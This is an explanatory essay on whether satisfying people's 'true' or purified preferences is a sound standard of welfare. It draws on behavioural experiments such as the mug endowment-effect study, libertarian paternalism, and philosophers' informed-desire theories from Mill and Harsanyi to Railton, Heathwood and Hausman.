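# Is Satisfying True Preferences a Valid Standard of Welfare When People Are Not Fully Rational?

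## What are true preferences?

Welfare economists evaluate policies by how well off they leave people. For most of the past century, they have usually measured this by preference satisfaction, on which a person is better off the higher she gets in her own ranking of the possibilities. Economists thought they could observe that ranking in what people chose. Since the 1970s, however, psychologists and behavioural economists have collected many cases in which people's choices do not fit any single ranking. A common response has been to keep preference satisfaction as the measure but apply it to a person's true preferences, meaning those she would act on if she had full information, paid full attention, could reason without limit and had complete self-control. Some authors call these latent, underlying or purified preferences.

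### Preferences and choices

Economists and philosophers use the word "preference" to mean a comparison that someone makes from her own point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. Ranking coffee above tea is therefore a preference, but just liking coffee is not. The philosopher Daniel Hausman adds that a preference in economics is total, meaning that it takes into account everything the person thinks relevant to the comparison, as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden explain in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016).

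This definition does not mention pleasure. Economists once largely agreed that people choose whatever they expect to please them most. In the 1900s Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and proposed that social scientists use only rankings of options. These rankings do not include the reasons a person prefers one option to another.

In rational choice theory, a person ranks all options consistently and chooses the highest-ranked one available.

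Completeness means that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot say whether she would rather lose the pyramids at Giza or the giant panda has an incomplete ranking, because she has reached no judgement about how the two losses compare, not even that they are equally bad.

Transitivity means that if a person finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then she finds A at least as good as C. People can break this rule without being foolish. Suppose a person who likes her coffee unsweetened is offered a row of 1,000 cups, the first without sugar and each of the others with one more grain than the cup before it. She cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. A cycle is a worse problem. If she prefers A to B, B to C and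 C to A, then none of the three is best, and an economist cannot give her what she ranks highest.

A ranking is context-independent if it stays the same when the situation changes only in ways that have no bearing on the person's interests, such as the wording of a question or the order of items on a list. It is not always obvious which changes those are. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would take an apple if there were also an orange. The orange reverses her choice between an apple and nothing, but she isn't making a mistake, because taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two. Hausman describes context-dependent preferences as depending on "factors that ought to be irrelevant", so somebody has to judge which factors those are.

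If preferences have all three properties, and people pick the highest-ranked option they can get, then their choices are evidence of their preferences. If someone takes X when she could have had Y, she ranks X at least as high as Y. With enough such observations, an economist can reconstruct her whole ranking without asking her anything. Drawing conclusions about her welfare requires one more assumption, that whatever she ranks higher is better for her. Cost-benefit analysis, the standard method for evaluating public projects, depends on both steps. Analysts treat what people will pay as a sign of their preferences, and the satisfaction of those preferences as a measure of welfare. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, call the method's claims to guide policy tenuous.

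### One mug, two values

An experiment with coffee mugs shows how the first step can fail. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) randomly divided 77 students at Simon Fraser University into sellers, choosers and buyers. Sellers each received a mug and said whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices from $0 to $9.25. Choosers received no mug and said whether they would rather have a mug or the cash at each amount. Buyers said at which prices they would buy a mug. The median value of a mug was $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers.

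The key comparison is between sellers and choosers, because both groups faced the same choice at every amount on the form. They could go home with a mug or with that much more money. Buyers, who had to give up money to get a mug, valued it at nearly the same figure as choosers, who did not. The experimenters therefore put the gap between sellers and choosers down to the sellers' reluctance to give up a mug they already had. When they repeated the experiment with 117 students at the University of British Columbia, leaving the price tags on the mugs, the median values were $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers.

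Each student answered either as a seller or as a chooser, so the inconsistency is inferred from comparing different students. Because roles were assigned at random, the sellers are unlikely to have been fonder of mugs than the choosers, and the typical student would presumably have named a much higher figure as a seller than as a chooser. Later experimenters have made the gap disappear by changing the procedure, and its cause is still disputed.

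Lecouteux, in *From Homo Economicus to Homo Psychologicus* (2016), constructs a case in which a person contradicts himself. Luke has just opened a bank account and is due a bonus. If the manager offers him either €200 in cash or an asset worth €600 that has a two-in-three chance of becoming worthless, he takes the cash. If she first gives him the asset and then offers to buy it back for €200, he keeps it. The two offers are identical in money terms, and no single ranking of the cash and the asset fits both choices unless he is indifferent between them. His choices are consistent with experimental results on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

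Suppose a welfare economist has to judge whether a city should supply mugs at a cost of $5 each. Valued at the choosers' median of $3.12, each mug would waste nearly $2, but valued at the sellers' median of $7.12, it would yield a gain of more than $2. Infante and colleagues accept that already owning a mug, rather than having the chance to choose one, is a poor reason for valuing it twice as highly. But this doesn't settle whether $7.12 is irrationally high or $3.12 irrationally low. They contrast such cases with a household that buys its energy on an expensive tariff when a rival firm sells exactly the same product for less. The final bill ranks the tariffs, and hardly anyone would object to calling the household's choice a mistake. There is no similar independent way to rank a mug against $5.

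Preference purification is an attempt to measure a person's welfare even when her choices are inconsistent. Economists attribute the inconsistency to faulty reasoning, work out what the person would have chosen had she reasoned properly, and measure her welfare by how well that reconstructed preference is satisfied.

### The cafeteria

The idea owes much of its influence to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, one of the three experimenters with the mugs. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003), they imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever they come to early in the line. She has to put something first. She could arrange the food to make the customers best off, all things considered. She could arrange it at random, or to make them as obese as possible, but Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone would recommend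 either. Or she could give people what they would choose on their own, which is what many opponents of paternalism (influencing people's choices for their own good) would want. But if customers take cake when the cake comes first and fruit when the fruit does, there may be nothing that they would choose on their own. In that case, Sunstein and Thaler write, their true preferences "do not formally exist", and the director is left with arranging the food to make them best off.

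The same thing happens with retirement saving, where much more is at stake than in choosing lunch. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, cite a study in which initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 per cent when employers enrolled employees automatically and left them free to opt out.

To do what is best for her customers, the director needs to know what "best" means. Sunstein and Thaler describe decisions that are inferior in terms of a person's own welfare as those the person would change with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of self-control. In their book *Nudge* (2008), they add full attention to the list and say they aim to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Infante and colleagues combine the two statements and interpret a customer's welfare as given by his true preferences, which are the preferences he would have revealed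 if no shortage of attention, information, cognitive ability or self-control had affected his choice.

That reading fits the book better than the cafeteria example. If the customers have no true preferences about lunch, the director cannot be consulting those preferences. The two authors also described the goal differently in their paper for economists, where they wanted "better off" to be measured "as objectively as possible".

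Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, later distinguished people who had a preference before being nudged from people who did not. An employee who thinks the pension plan is a terrific idea but has not got around to joining has a preference that automatic enrolment satisfies. A smoker who wishes he could quit, and does so because he cannot bear the pictures on the packet, also gets what he wanted beforehand. Mary, however, has no earlier preference between her insurer's cheap Bronze health plan and its expensive Gold plan, and will prefer whichever one it enrols her in. Sunstein concedes that in such cases "as judged by themselves" does not single out one answer, and that choosing between the plans requires some direct inquiry into welfare. Sugden (2018), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, replies that *Nudge* switches between two interpretations of the phrase,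 and that the book would have been less persuasive had it kept to either one.

Sunstein also says that the guiding aim is welfare, and that people's own judgements are a good but imperfect test of it. This implies that welfare is something other than those judgements, and leaves open whether even a perfectly informed judgement would always match it.

### Three separate claims

Lecouteux breaks the case for helping people to satisfy their true preferences into three claims:

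- **Existence.** Each person has true preferences, in the form of a single complete, transitive and context-independent ranking that would determine her choices if she could reason correctly.
- **Standard.** Satisfying those preferences is the right criterion for judging how well things go for her.
- **Identification.** An observer can find out what they are.

The claim that true preferences exist is stronger than it may look. A person freed from every error would presumably still choose something, but her choices might not be consistent, and critics doubt that each of us has an "inner rational agent" whose choices would be. If Luke has no consistent underlying ranking, his two answers are not evidence of a mistake, because he has no true preference that either answer could get wrong. If he has such a ranking but nobody can discover it, a well-meaning bank manager is right to try to satisfy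 it but cannot know how. And if the standard itself is wrong, the manager may fully satisfy his true preferences and do him no good.

Satisfying true preferences could fail as a standard of welfare even if those preferences exist and other people can identify them. The standard is a claim about value, and facts about what a person would choose don't by themselves establish that getting it is good for her. Suppose a woman gives up a career she loves to look after her brother. She has thought through what she will lose, and she tells her friends that this is what she prefers. They know her true preference, but it doesn't follow that satisfying it makes her own life go better. She may have chosen as she did knowing that her life would go worse. Hausman and McPherson deny that welfare is preference satisfaction because preferences are not always self-interested and because false beliefs can lead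 people to prefer what is worse for them. Purifying preferences addresses the false beliefs but doesn't make the preferences self-interested.

A defender can answer that only preferences about the person's own life should count. Philosophers call this filtering or "laundering" preferences. It may well be the right fix, but it requires a view about which preferences bear on welfare, and we can't get that view just by ruling out reasoning errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that paternalism is hard to avoid if anyone but the person herself does the filtering. Lecouteux points out that Pareto, whose model of the rational chooser economists adopted, meant it to describe behaviour in markets and attached no value judgement to it.

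The standard of welfare is also a separate matter from what governments should do. Readers easily confuse the two because Sunstein and Thaler introduced true preferences while defending a kind of paternalism. Hausman, however, supports preference purification as a way of measuring welfare but has serious reservations about nudges, the small changes of presentation by which Sunstein and Thaler would steer people. Someone can believe that true preferences determine what is good for a person and still not trust officials to act on them. Sunstein and Thaler themselves grant that the risks of government mistake and overreaching are real. It is equally coherent to reject the standard and support paternalism. Lecouteux, who rejects it, thinks there are many good reasons for paternalistic policies against obesity, and doubts only that "it is what we would do if we were rational" is one of them. Anyone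 who rejects the standard does need another one, such as happiness or the range of opportunities people have.

Lecouteux raises three objections to the standard itself that apply even if true preferences exist. First, a departure from rational choice theory need not be a mistake, because a person can be content with incoherent preferences. Second, when results depend on what others do, people who try to satisfy their true preferences can end up satisfying them less well than if they had acted otherwise. Third, feelings such as the fear of flying affect how well someone's life goes, even when she has no good reason for them.

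## Why make true preferences the standard of welfare?

The case for true preferences starts from a presumption most economists share, that each person is the best judge of her own well-being. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gives two reasons for it. The first, from classical liberalism, is that a person's views about her life take priority because it is her life. The second is that she knows how she feels, while other people can only make educated guesses. Neither reason gives her special authority over ordinary facts, but most choices depend on facts as well as feelings.

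### Norma and the fruit

Bernheim imagines a woman called Norma who has to pick one of two closed boxes. The red box contains apples and the yellow one contains pears. She once looked inside both, but she now misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas. She prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears, so she takes the yellow box and gets pears when she could have had apples.

Norma's ranking of the fruits is what Bernheim calls a direct judgement, because it concerns things she wants for their own sake. Her ranking of the boxes is an indirect judgement, because a box is only a means of getting fruit. Only her indirect judgement is faulty, and it is faulty because it conflicts with her direct one. Someone who tells her what is in the boxes is therefore correcting her by her own standards, and she would take the red box if she looked again.

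Perhaps Norma cares about fruit only for the satisfaction she gets from eating it. In that case apples are also a means, and she could be wrong about them. Bernheim thinks this makes little difference so long as she has eaten enough apples, pears and bananas to know what each is like. Her choice between open boxes will then reflect what she ultimately wants.

According to Bernheim, behavioural economists have found many faulty indirect judgements but have not shown that anyone's direct judgements are faulty. If Norma knows what eating apples is like, an analyst who thinks she overrates them is only disagreeing with her about what makes a good life, and no experiment makes his opinion better than hers. A sceptic could reply that nearly every choice we observe is indirect, and that human reasoning is too unreliable for any of these choices to deserve deference. Bernheim answers that the research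 points to problems in limited areas, not a general incapacity.

This is a good argument for correcting people's factual errors before deferring to them. It is less clearly an argument for true preferences in the full sense, which form a single consistent ranking. The students who valued mugs so differently as sellers and as choosers already knew what a mug was, so telling them more about mugs would presumably not have closed the gap. Bernheim doubts that people have a complete ranking, and accepts that deference will sometimes leave open which of two things is better for someone.

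### The dearer tariff

The standard looks most convincing in cases like that of the household on the expensive energy tariff. Suppose it pays £1,200 a year for electricity that a rival firm would supply for £1,050. Tariffs are like Norma's boxes, in that hardly anyone wants one for its own sake. Infante and colleagues cite research showing that consumers often miss the cheapest supplier when tariffs are complex. (A household that knows about the saving, but would rather pay £150 than spend an afternoon on paperwork, is not making a mistake.)

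The tariff case is easy because we can rank the tariffs by their bills, whatever the household believes about them. When someone chooses between an apple and a Mars bar, another of Infante and colleagues' examples, the better option depends on how much that person values health against chocolate, which we can't read off a bill. The tariff example therefore shows that people can choose against their own true preferences, but not how to recognise when they have done so in harder cases.

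Economists would understandably like to treat the harder cases in the same way. Infante and colleagues contrast the household with a two-year-old whose parent limits how much chocolate he eats. The child wants an experience that really is pleasant, so he isn't making a mistake, but his parent overrules him for the sake of his health. Steering an adult from cake towards fruit helps him do what he wants if choosing cake is a mistake like the household's. Otherwise, the person steering him is acting more like the parent.

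### From Mill to Railton

Philosophers were working on the idea long before behavioural economists took it up. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces it to John Stuart Mill, who proposed to settle which of two things is better for a person by asking which she would prefer if she were fully acquainted with both. Henry Sidgwick suggested that a person's good is what she would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like.

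The economist John Harsanyi gave the phrase "true preferences" a definite meaning. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1982), he starts from the principle of preference autonomy, which holds that a person's own wants and preferences are the only ultimate test of what is good or bad for him. Yet people do want things that are bad for them. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good, can call such wants irrational because their objects will not produce pleasure. Harsanyi cannot say this, because he thinks that people want much besides pleasure, such as a good job or a friend's happiness. He says instead that someone who wants what is bad for him is acting against his own deeper preferences.

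Harsanyi separates manifest preferences from true ones. A person's manifest preferences are those that show in his behaviour, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. His true preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. The main attraction of this standard is that it lets us say someone wants what is bad for him without appealing to anyone's values but his own.

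In a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi applies the test to Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. Ron's actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A, because B would not work and A is the best medicine for him. Addiction is a harder case. If an addict has thought carefully about the facts and decided that he would be better off without the drug, Harsanyi takes that as his informed preference, even if he gives in whenever the urge comes. But if another addict thinks just as carefully and decides that he would be better off continuing, Harsanyi accepts that as his informed preference too.

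Harsanyi also excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility, the total he thinks morality should maximise, even when they are among someone's true preferences. This limits what we owe each other, but a spiteful person may still gain when his spite is satisfied.

Other philosophers proposed different corrections. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), asked which desires would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly brought the relevant facts to mind. James Griffin, in *Well-Being* (1986), counted desires that people form with a proper appreciation of what they desire. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), applied the test to whole plans of life. He held that a person's good depends on the plan she would choose with "deliberative rationality", after carefully considering what each plan would involve, in full awareness of the relevant facts.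 He imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepted that if this really is the man's nature, a good life for him is one organised around counting grass.

Peter Railton (1986) proposed treating a person's fully informed self as her adviser. A tourist lost in Naples needs a map, but a version of her who knew every street would have no desire for one. Railton therefore asks what the informed version would want for the tourist as she actually is, which is a map. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, states the view as the claim that something is good for a person if and only if her fully informed self, contemplating her situation, would want her to want it. Shemmer objects that the adviser could not want her to want something that it would be irrational for her to want, and what she could rationally come to want depends on how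 much the adviser could convey to her. If Shemmer is right, the person's ignorance limits the advice, even though the adviser was supposed to be free of that ignorance.

### Would actual desires do?

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, doubts that we need to idealise desires at all. On Heathwood's theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she actually wants for its own sake. Each satisfied desire adds value and each frustrated desire subtracts value, in proportion to the desire's strength, and the value of her life is the sum. She must also still want the thing when she gets it.

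The usual objection is that people want things that harm them. One of Heathwood's examples is a thirsty man who wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted. If his thirst has a strength of 5 and the illness would frustrate desires with a total strength of 20, his score is 5 − 20 = −15 if he drinks and −5 if he doesn't. So the theory correctly implies that he would be better off thirsty. Quenching his thirst is good in itself but bad all things considered, because it leads to illness. To test whether it is good in itself, Heathwood asks us to compare the few minutes after the man drinks, before the illness sets in, with the same few minutes spent thirsty. It is hard to deny that those minutes go better if he drinks. Heathwood deals with the person who avoids the dentist in the same way. That person gets what he wants today, but later loses more through toothache and not being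 able to eat the food he likes.

If this is right, the clear cases prove less than they seemed to. Norma wants fruit, not boxes. The household wants cheap electricity, and Ron wants to get well. Each is mistaken about how to get something they already want, and we can say so without working out what an error-free person would prefer.

Idealising preferences makes more of a difference when information would change what someone wants for its own sake. Sobel gives the example of a person who would love pineapple but doesn't want any because she has never tasted it. Even here, Heathwood has an answer. The person will presumably want the pineapple once she is eating it, and that satisfied desire counts in favour of the life in which she tries it.

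Adding up people's satisfied actual desires runs into trouble when someone can increase the total by creating new desires. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines an offer to addict you to a drug that gives no pleasure. You would wake every morning with a very strong desire for a dose, and you could always satisfy it at once because the drug is plentiful and harmless. The total would go up every day, but few people would accept the offer. Harsanyi can explain why the offer is bad, because his theory relies on what you would prefer if you knew all of this, and you would prefer not to be addicted. Heathwood mentions Parfit's case but leaves it aside. The case seems a better argument for consulting people's considered preferences than polluted rivers or more expensive tariffs are.

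### Why correct the watch?

Some people think that a person's preferences make things good for her. David Enoch, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), asks what entitles them to correct those preferences first. As Sobel sets out the argument, suppose you want to know the time, so you charge your watch's battery and have the mechanism cleaned. This is sensible because the time doesn't depend on your watch. If the correct time were whatever your watch happened to read, you would have no reason to repair it. Enoch thinks the same is true of preferences. If a person's preferences make things good for her, her present ones should be able to do so, even if they contain errors. If we insist on correcting them, we seem to be assuming that there is already a fact about what is good for her, and that her corrected preferences are a better guide to it.

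Sobel replies by describing a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might have him cleanse his palate between flavours, make sure he is equally hungry each time, and change the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always affect the same flavour. These steps help ensure that he is responding to the ice cream, and the tester can take them without knowing which flavour will win. Similarly, a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would get. We inform her so that her desire will be for the actual marriage, and we can do that without first deciding what she ought to desire. Enoch was not persuaded, and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

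Sobel's reply is convincing about information, but the true preferences Sunstein and Thaler describe also require unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. A man who takes a second slice of cake, knowing exactly how it will taste and what it will do to his weight, wants the cake as it really is, so if his preference needs correcting, it must be for some other reason. Nor does the reply explain why inconsistent preferences need correcting, since Luke, who takes €200 rather than the risky asset but won't sell the asset for €200, may understand both offers perfectly. Sobel mentions another possible justification, that a person who forms her desires in the light of the facts is more rational, but does not rely on it.

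### One mind, many lives

Even if full information is the right requirement, it may be impossible to meet. To compare life as a nun with life as a jazz musician, an ideal adviser would need to know what each is like from the inside. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable, using a first kiss as one example. A person may have several possible first kisses open to her, but once she has had one, she cannot experience the others as someone who has never kissed anyone. We could imagine wiping her memory after each kiss. But she would need all her memories back to compare them, and it is doubtful that someone who has had a hundred kisses can accurately recall what it was like to have had none.

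Connie Rosati (1995) raised a different worry, about authority. Knowing so much would change a person, and the actual person might not recognise the fully informed one as someone whose judgements should count for her. Don Loeb (1995) similarly argued that the informed counterpart would be so different that it is hard to see why his wishes should matter, even those he has for the actual person. Railton's adviser avoids the mistake of giving the tourist the expert's desires, but the tourist can still ask why she should care what someone so different from her wants for her.

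Some philosophers still defend the approach despite these objections. In 2009 Sobel still thought informed desire the most plausible account of well-being. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) rejects the demand for full information as untenable and defends a weaker standard, on which welfare consists in satisfying the preferences people can form with accurate information and considered judgement about their options. How much information they need depends on the person and the choice. An employee comparing two pension plans should know the fees and the likely payouts, but she doesn't need to know what it is like to live a very different life, such as a nun's.

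This weaker requirement is sensible and probably covers most of the decisions that welfare economists study, but somebody has to decide how much information is enough. McQuillin and Sugden (2012) call complete information and unlimited cognition "inescapably normative" ideas, and sufficient information seems no less normative. Fumagalli also allows that the preferences that count may be incompletely informed and partly inconsistent. The standard he defends therefore differs somewhat from the one Harsanyi proposed and from the one Sunstein and Thaler's description implies.

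### Preferences that fit the circumstances

Suppose a girl grows up in a village where women do not work outside the home, and she comes to want nothing else. At thirty she learns, accurately and in detail, how women with jobs live in the nearest city, and she still prefers her own life. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive, because they have adjusted to what the person could expect to get. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued that people who live with long deprivation often scale down their desires, so satisfying those desires need not mean their lives are going well.

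Her preference may pass all of Harsanyi's tests, since she has the facts, has reasoned carefully and is calm. It might even survive Brandt's harder test, which would have her repeatedly picture the other life. It is also unclear whether a preference's origin can discredit it. Heathwood considers someone who wants a home haircutting gadget only because he has watched too many late-night advertisements. If he has lost interest by the time it arrives, it does him no good. But if it delights him, Heathwood thinks he has benefited, however he came to want it. People also adapt in ways we admire, as when an injured runner takes up painting and comes to prefer it.

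The case of the woman in the village troubles most people because they think she could have had a much better life. A defender of true preferences can agree, but only if the woman would prefer that other life under the right conditions. Anyone who thinks her life is worse regardless of what she would prefer is using another standard, perhaps a list of goods that includes education and independence.

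A related problem arises when a policy changes the preferences that economists use to evaluate it. Mary, who will prefer whichever health plan her insurer enrols her in, is a small example, and climate policy provides much larger ones. Economists usually assume that people have fixed preferences for their current way of life. VoxEU's *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous* explains that, on this assumption, a policy to reduce meat-eating could lower welfare if people have a strong taste for meat. But Mattauch, Hepburn and colleagues observe in *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences* that campaigns against smoking and drink-driving succeeded partly because people's preferences changed. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016) argue that policies which change preferences can also change the cost of cutting emissions, and with it the best carbon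 tax rate.

Suppose a city plans to replace car lanes with cycle lanes. Ana, who drives to work, fully understands the plan and would rather keep the car lanes. Ten years after the change, she cycles everywhere and, equally well informed, would not go back. The policy made her worse off by her earlier preferences but better off by her later ones. Had the city left the roads alone, she would have gone on preferring the car lanes, so she would end up approving of either choice. Neither preference rests on an error that could be corrected.

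Harsanyi's theory uses only the preferences a person has, or would have if informed, at present. This avoids the contradiction, but it makes the decision depend on whatever tastes people have on the day of the assessment. The economist von Weizsäcker offers a more ambitious reply in *Can We Maintain Normative Individualism when Allowing for Preferences to Be Adaptive?* He studies people whose past consumption leads them to value what they already have above the alternatives. He shows that if such people count each step as an improvement when they take it, they will not end up back where they started. This protects welfare analysis from one kind of incoherence, but it doesn't help the city. Ana prefers car lanes while she drives and cycle lanes while she cycles, so she would not count a move in either direction as an improvement at the time, which leaves the two cities unranked.

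Railton's adviser could settle the matter by comparing Ana's two lives with full knowledge of both, if one mind can hold that knowledge. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026), in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, examines the problem for large-scale interventions such as those that concern environmental economists. Measuring happiness instead would not obviously avoid the problem, because institutions may also shape the aspirations by which people judge how their lives are going. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026), in the same journal, raises this possibility.

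### What well-being is, and what indicates it

Harsanyi, Railton and Heathwood disagree about which preferences count, but they all think that a person's good depends on what she wants or would want. On this constitutive view, being well off consists in having the right preferences satisfied. Hausman thinks that preferences are only evidence of well-being. He and McPherson argue that they are good evidence when people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of what will benefit them. If Norma prefers apples, the constitutive view implies that they are better for her because she prefers them, while Hausman's evidential view implies that, if all goes well, she prefers them because she can tell that they are better for her.

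Enoch's challenge is easy to answer on the evidential view. If preferences are evidence of a person's good, as a watch is evidence of the time, then of course we should correct their errors. A person who has the facts and has thought carefully is a better judge of her own good than one who hasn't. Hausman can therefore support preference purification without believing that purified preferences make anything good. He has also replied to critics that purification does not require an inner rational agent.

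Bernheim's argument from deference also seems to fit the evidential view better. If we defer to Norma because she knows how she feels and we don't, we are treating her preferences as evidence of some further fact about her welfare. The liberal reason, that it is her life, mainly concerns who should decide, and she can have the right to decide and still decide badly. So a person could accept both of Bernheim's reasons and still deny that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences.

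Fumagalli defends the constitutive view. He argues that most informed preferences concern things that nearly every theory would count as part of the person's welfare, and that rival theories have disputed cases of their own. He also argues that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs" than satisfying ill-informed or inconsistent ones. Hausman could accept this last claim, since it supports treating the satisfaction of such preferences as a good indicator of welfare. Fumagalli would need a further argument to show that welfare consists in satisfying them.

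The difference hardly matters for much practical work. Fumagalli (2022) notes in *Preferences versus opportunities* that both views support economists' practice of drawing conclusions about well-being from preferences. Under either view, the household should change its tariff. The difference matters when one of Hausman's conditions fails. In the case of the woman who gives up a career she loves to look after her brother, a constitutive theorist has to find a principled reason for leaving her preference out of the calculation. Hausman can just say that she wasn't choosing for her own benefit, so her choice is weak evidence of what benefits her. A constitutive theorist who finds no fault in the village woman's preference has to accept that satisfying it is good for her. Hausman can ask whether growing up with so few options has made her a poor judge, and look at other evidence, such as her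 health or the opinions of women who have lived both ways.

The two views also differ when a person has no consistent ranking. If Luke has no settled preference between the cash and the asset, neither is better for him on the constitutive view, whereas on the evidential view one may well be better, although we can't tell which from his choices.

The evidential view has its own problem. To say when people are good judges of their own good, an economist needs at least a rough idea of what that good is, and many economists adopted preferences as their measure partly to avoid that question. If Hausman is right, satisfying true preferences is strictly a way of estimating welfare rather than a standard of it, and the estimate will be better when people choose an energy tariff than when they give up a career out of love.

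## Would an error-free person have consistent preferences?

Economists need true preferences to be consistent, whether they think welfare consists in satisfying them or treat them only as good evidence of it. Suppose we corrected all of someone's errors and she still ranked cake above fruit on some days and below it on others, for no reason that mattered to her. We still wouldn't know which was better for her. Infante and colleagues argue that economists have given no good reason to expect consistency. People sometimes reason badly, but it doesn't follow that bad reasoning makes their choices inconsistent, or that good reasoning would make them consistent.

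### Where would the consistency come from?

The argument starts with Joe, a customer in Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria. He chooses whichever of cream cake and fruit is displayed more prominently, and would even pay a little extra for it. Because his choices depend on the display, the director can't use them to decide how to arrange the food, so she tries to follow his true preferences instead. This helps her only if his true preferences stay the same when she moves the food. If Joe truly prefers cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is, either arrangement will satisfy his true preference.

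A household can rank energy tariffs consistently by the size of its bill, but Joe has no such measure for ranking his options. Sunstein and Thaler want to make him better off as judged by himself, and Infante and colleagues point out that anyone with an objective measure of his welfare could apply it without asking what he would choose if he made no errors. Any consistency in his true preferences therefore has to come from his own reasoning. Economists who purify preferences mostly list the faults that this reasoning must be free of, but they do not describe the reasoning itself or explain how it would produce a consistent ranking.

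Hausman comes closer to explaining why an error-free person would have consistent preferences. He defines preferences as overall judgements of value, and someone who reasons soundly will not hold contradictory judgements. If Joe thinks that an item's place on the counter does not affect its value, he cannot soundly judge that cake is more valuable than fruit when the cake is at the front and less valuable when it is at the back. Transitivity similarly follows from the meaning of "more valuable".

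A person who reasons without error need not have complete preferences. Hausman calls completeness "a boundary condition on rational choice", meaning that preferences can determine all of a person's choices only if she has a preference between every two options. He doesn't claim that anyone who reasons soundly will reach a judgement about every pair.

### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

Sunstein and Thaler tease conventional economists for assuming that people have Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's willpower. Infante and colleagues imagine a man, SuperReasoner, who has all three and knows every published fact. He is otherwise exactly like Joe, with all of Joe's feelings. On Sunstein and Thaler's account, whatever SuperReasoner chooses is what Joe truly prefers. Would the cake's position affect SuperReasoner's choice?

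SuperReasoner knows everything that the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If there were a correct formula for trading health against enjoyment, he could apply it. But Infante and colleagues know of no argument, in behavioural economics or in rational choice theory, that such a formula exists. Suppose he thinks it through and cannot conclude that one option is more valuable or that the two are equally valuable. He still feels drawn, as Joe does, to whatever is at the front. He has the willpower to resist, but no reason to use it, since he doesn't think he would be choosing the worse option. So he takes cake on Monday, when the cake is at the front, and fruit on Tuesday, when the fruit is.

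It is hard to see what principle of sound reasoning SuperReasoner has broken. He has no judgement about which option is better, so he follows his inclination. He doesn't believe that moving a cake forward makes it more valuable, so his judgements don't contradict one another. If SuperReasoner can choose this way without error, an economist who sees Joe do the same cannot conclude that Joe has made an error.

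This doesn't prove that anyone's ranking has gaps. A defender of true preferences could say that most people, with enough thought, would find that they preferred one option to the other. Perhaps they would, but any gaps are likely to be where economists most need a ranking. A customer who has already decided that health matters more to him than cake probably won't be swayed by the order of the food unless he isn't paying attention.

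A defender could also insist that a fully rational person must have a preference between any two options. SuperReasoner would then have to fill each gap by forming a preference, arbitrarily if necessary, and sticking to it. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, takes this possibility seriously. Even if several rankings are equally reasonable, it may not be rational to switch between them depending on how a counter is arranged, because someone who never settles on one may be open to exploitation. But Thoma agrees with the critics that this does not help the economist. The economist cannot know which ranking SuperReasoner would have picked, and even if she could, Joe's own interests would be as indefinite as before. If SuperReasoner had settled on fruit by a mental coin toss, for example, that would be a very poor reason for telling Joe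 that he really wants fruit.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues say that economists who purify preferences picture each of us as an "inner rational agent" inside a "psychological shell". The agent has a complete and consistent ranking of options, but the shell gives it bad information, makes errors in its calculations and fails to carry out its decisions. Purifying someone's preferences means working out what the agent would have done with a better shell. Sunstein and Thaler contrast real people with "Econs", the perfectly rational beings of economics textbooks, but this picture treats real people as faulty Econs.

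Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, use "inner rational agent" as a metaphor for a capacity that economists assume everyone has, to reach context-independent judgements by reasoning without error. They find this an odd assumption for behavioural economists, since behavioural economics began as an attempt to find out how people actually make decisions. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had already pointed out in 1996 that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

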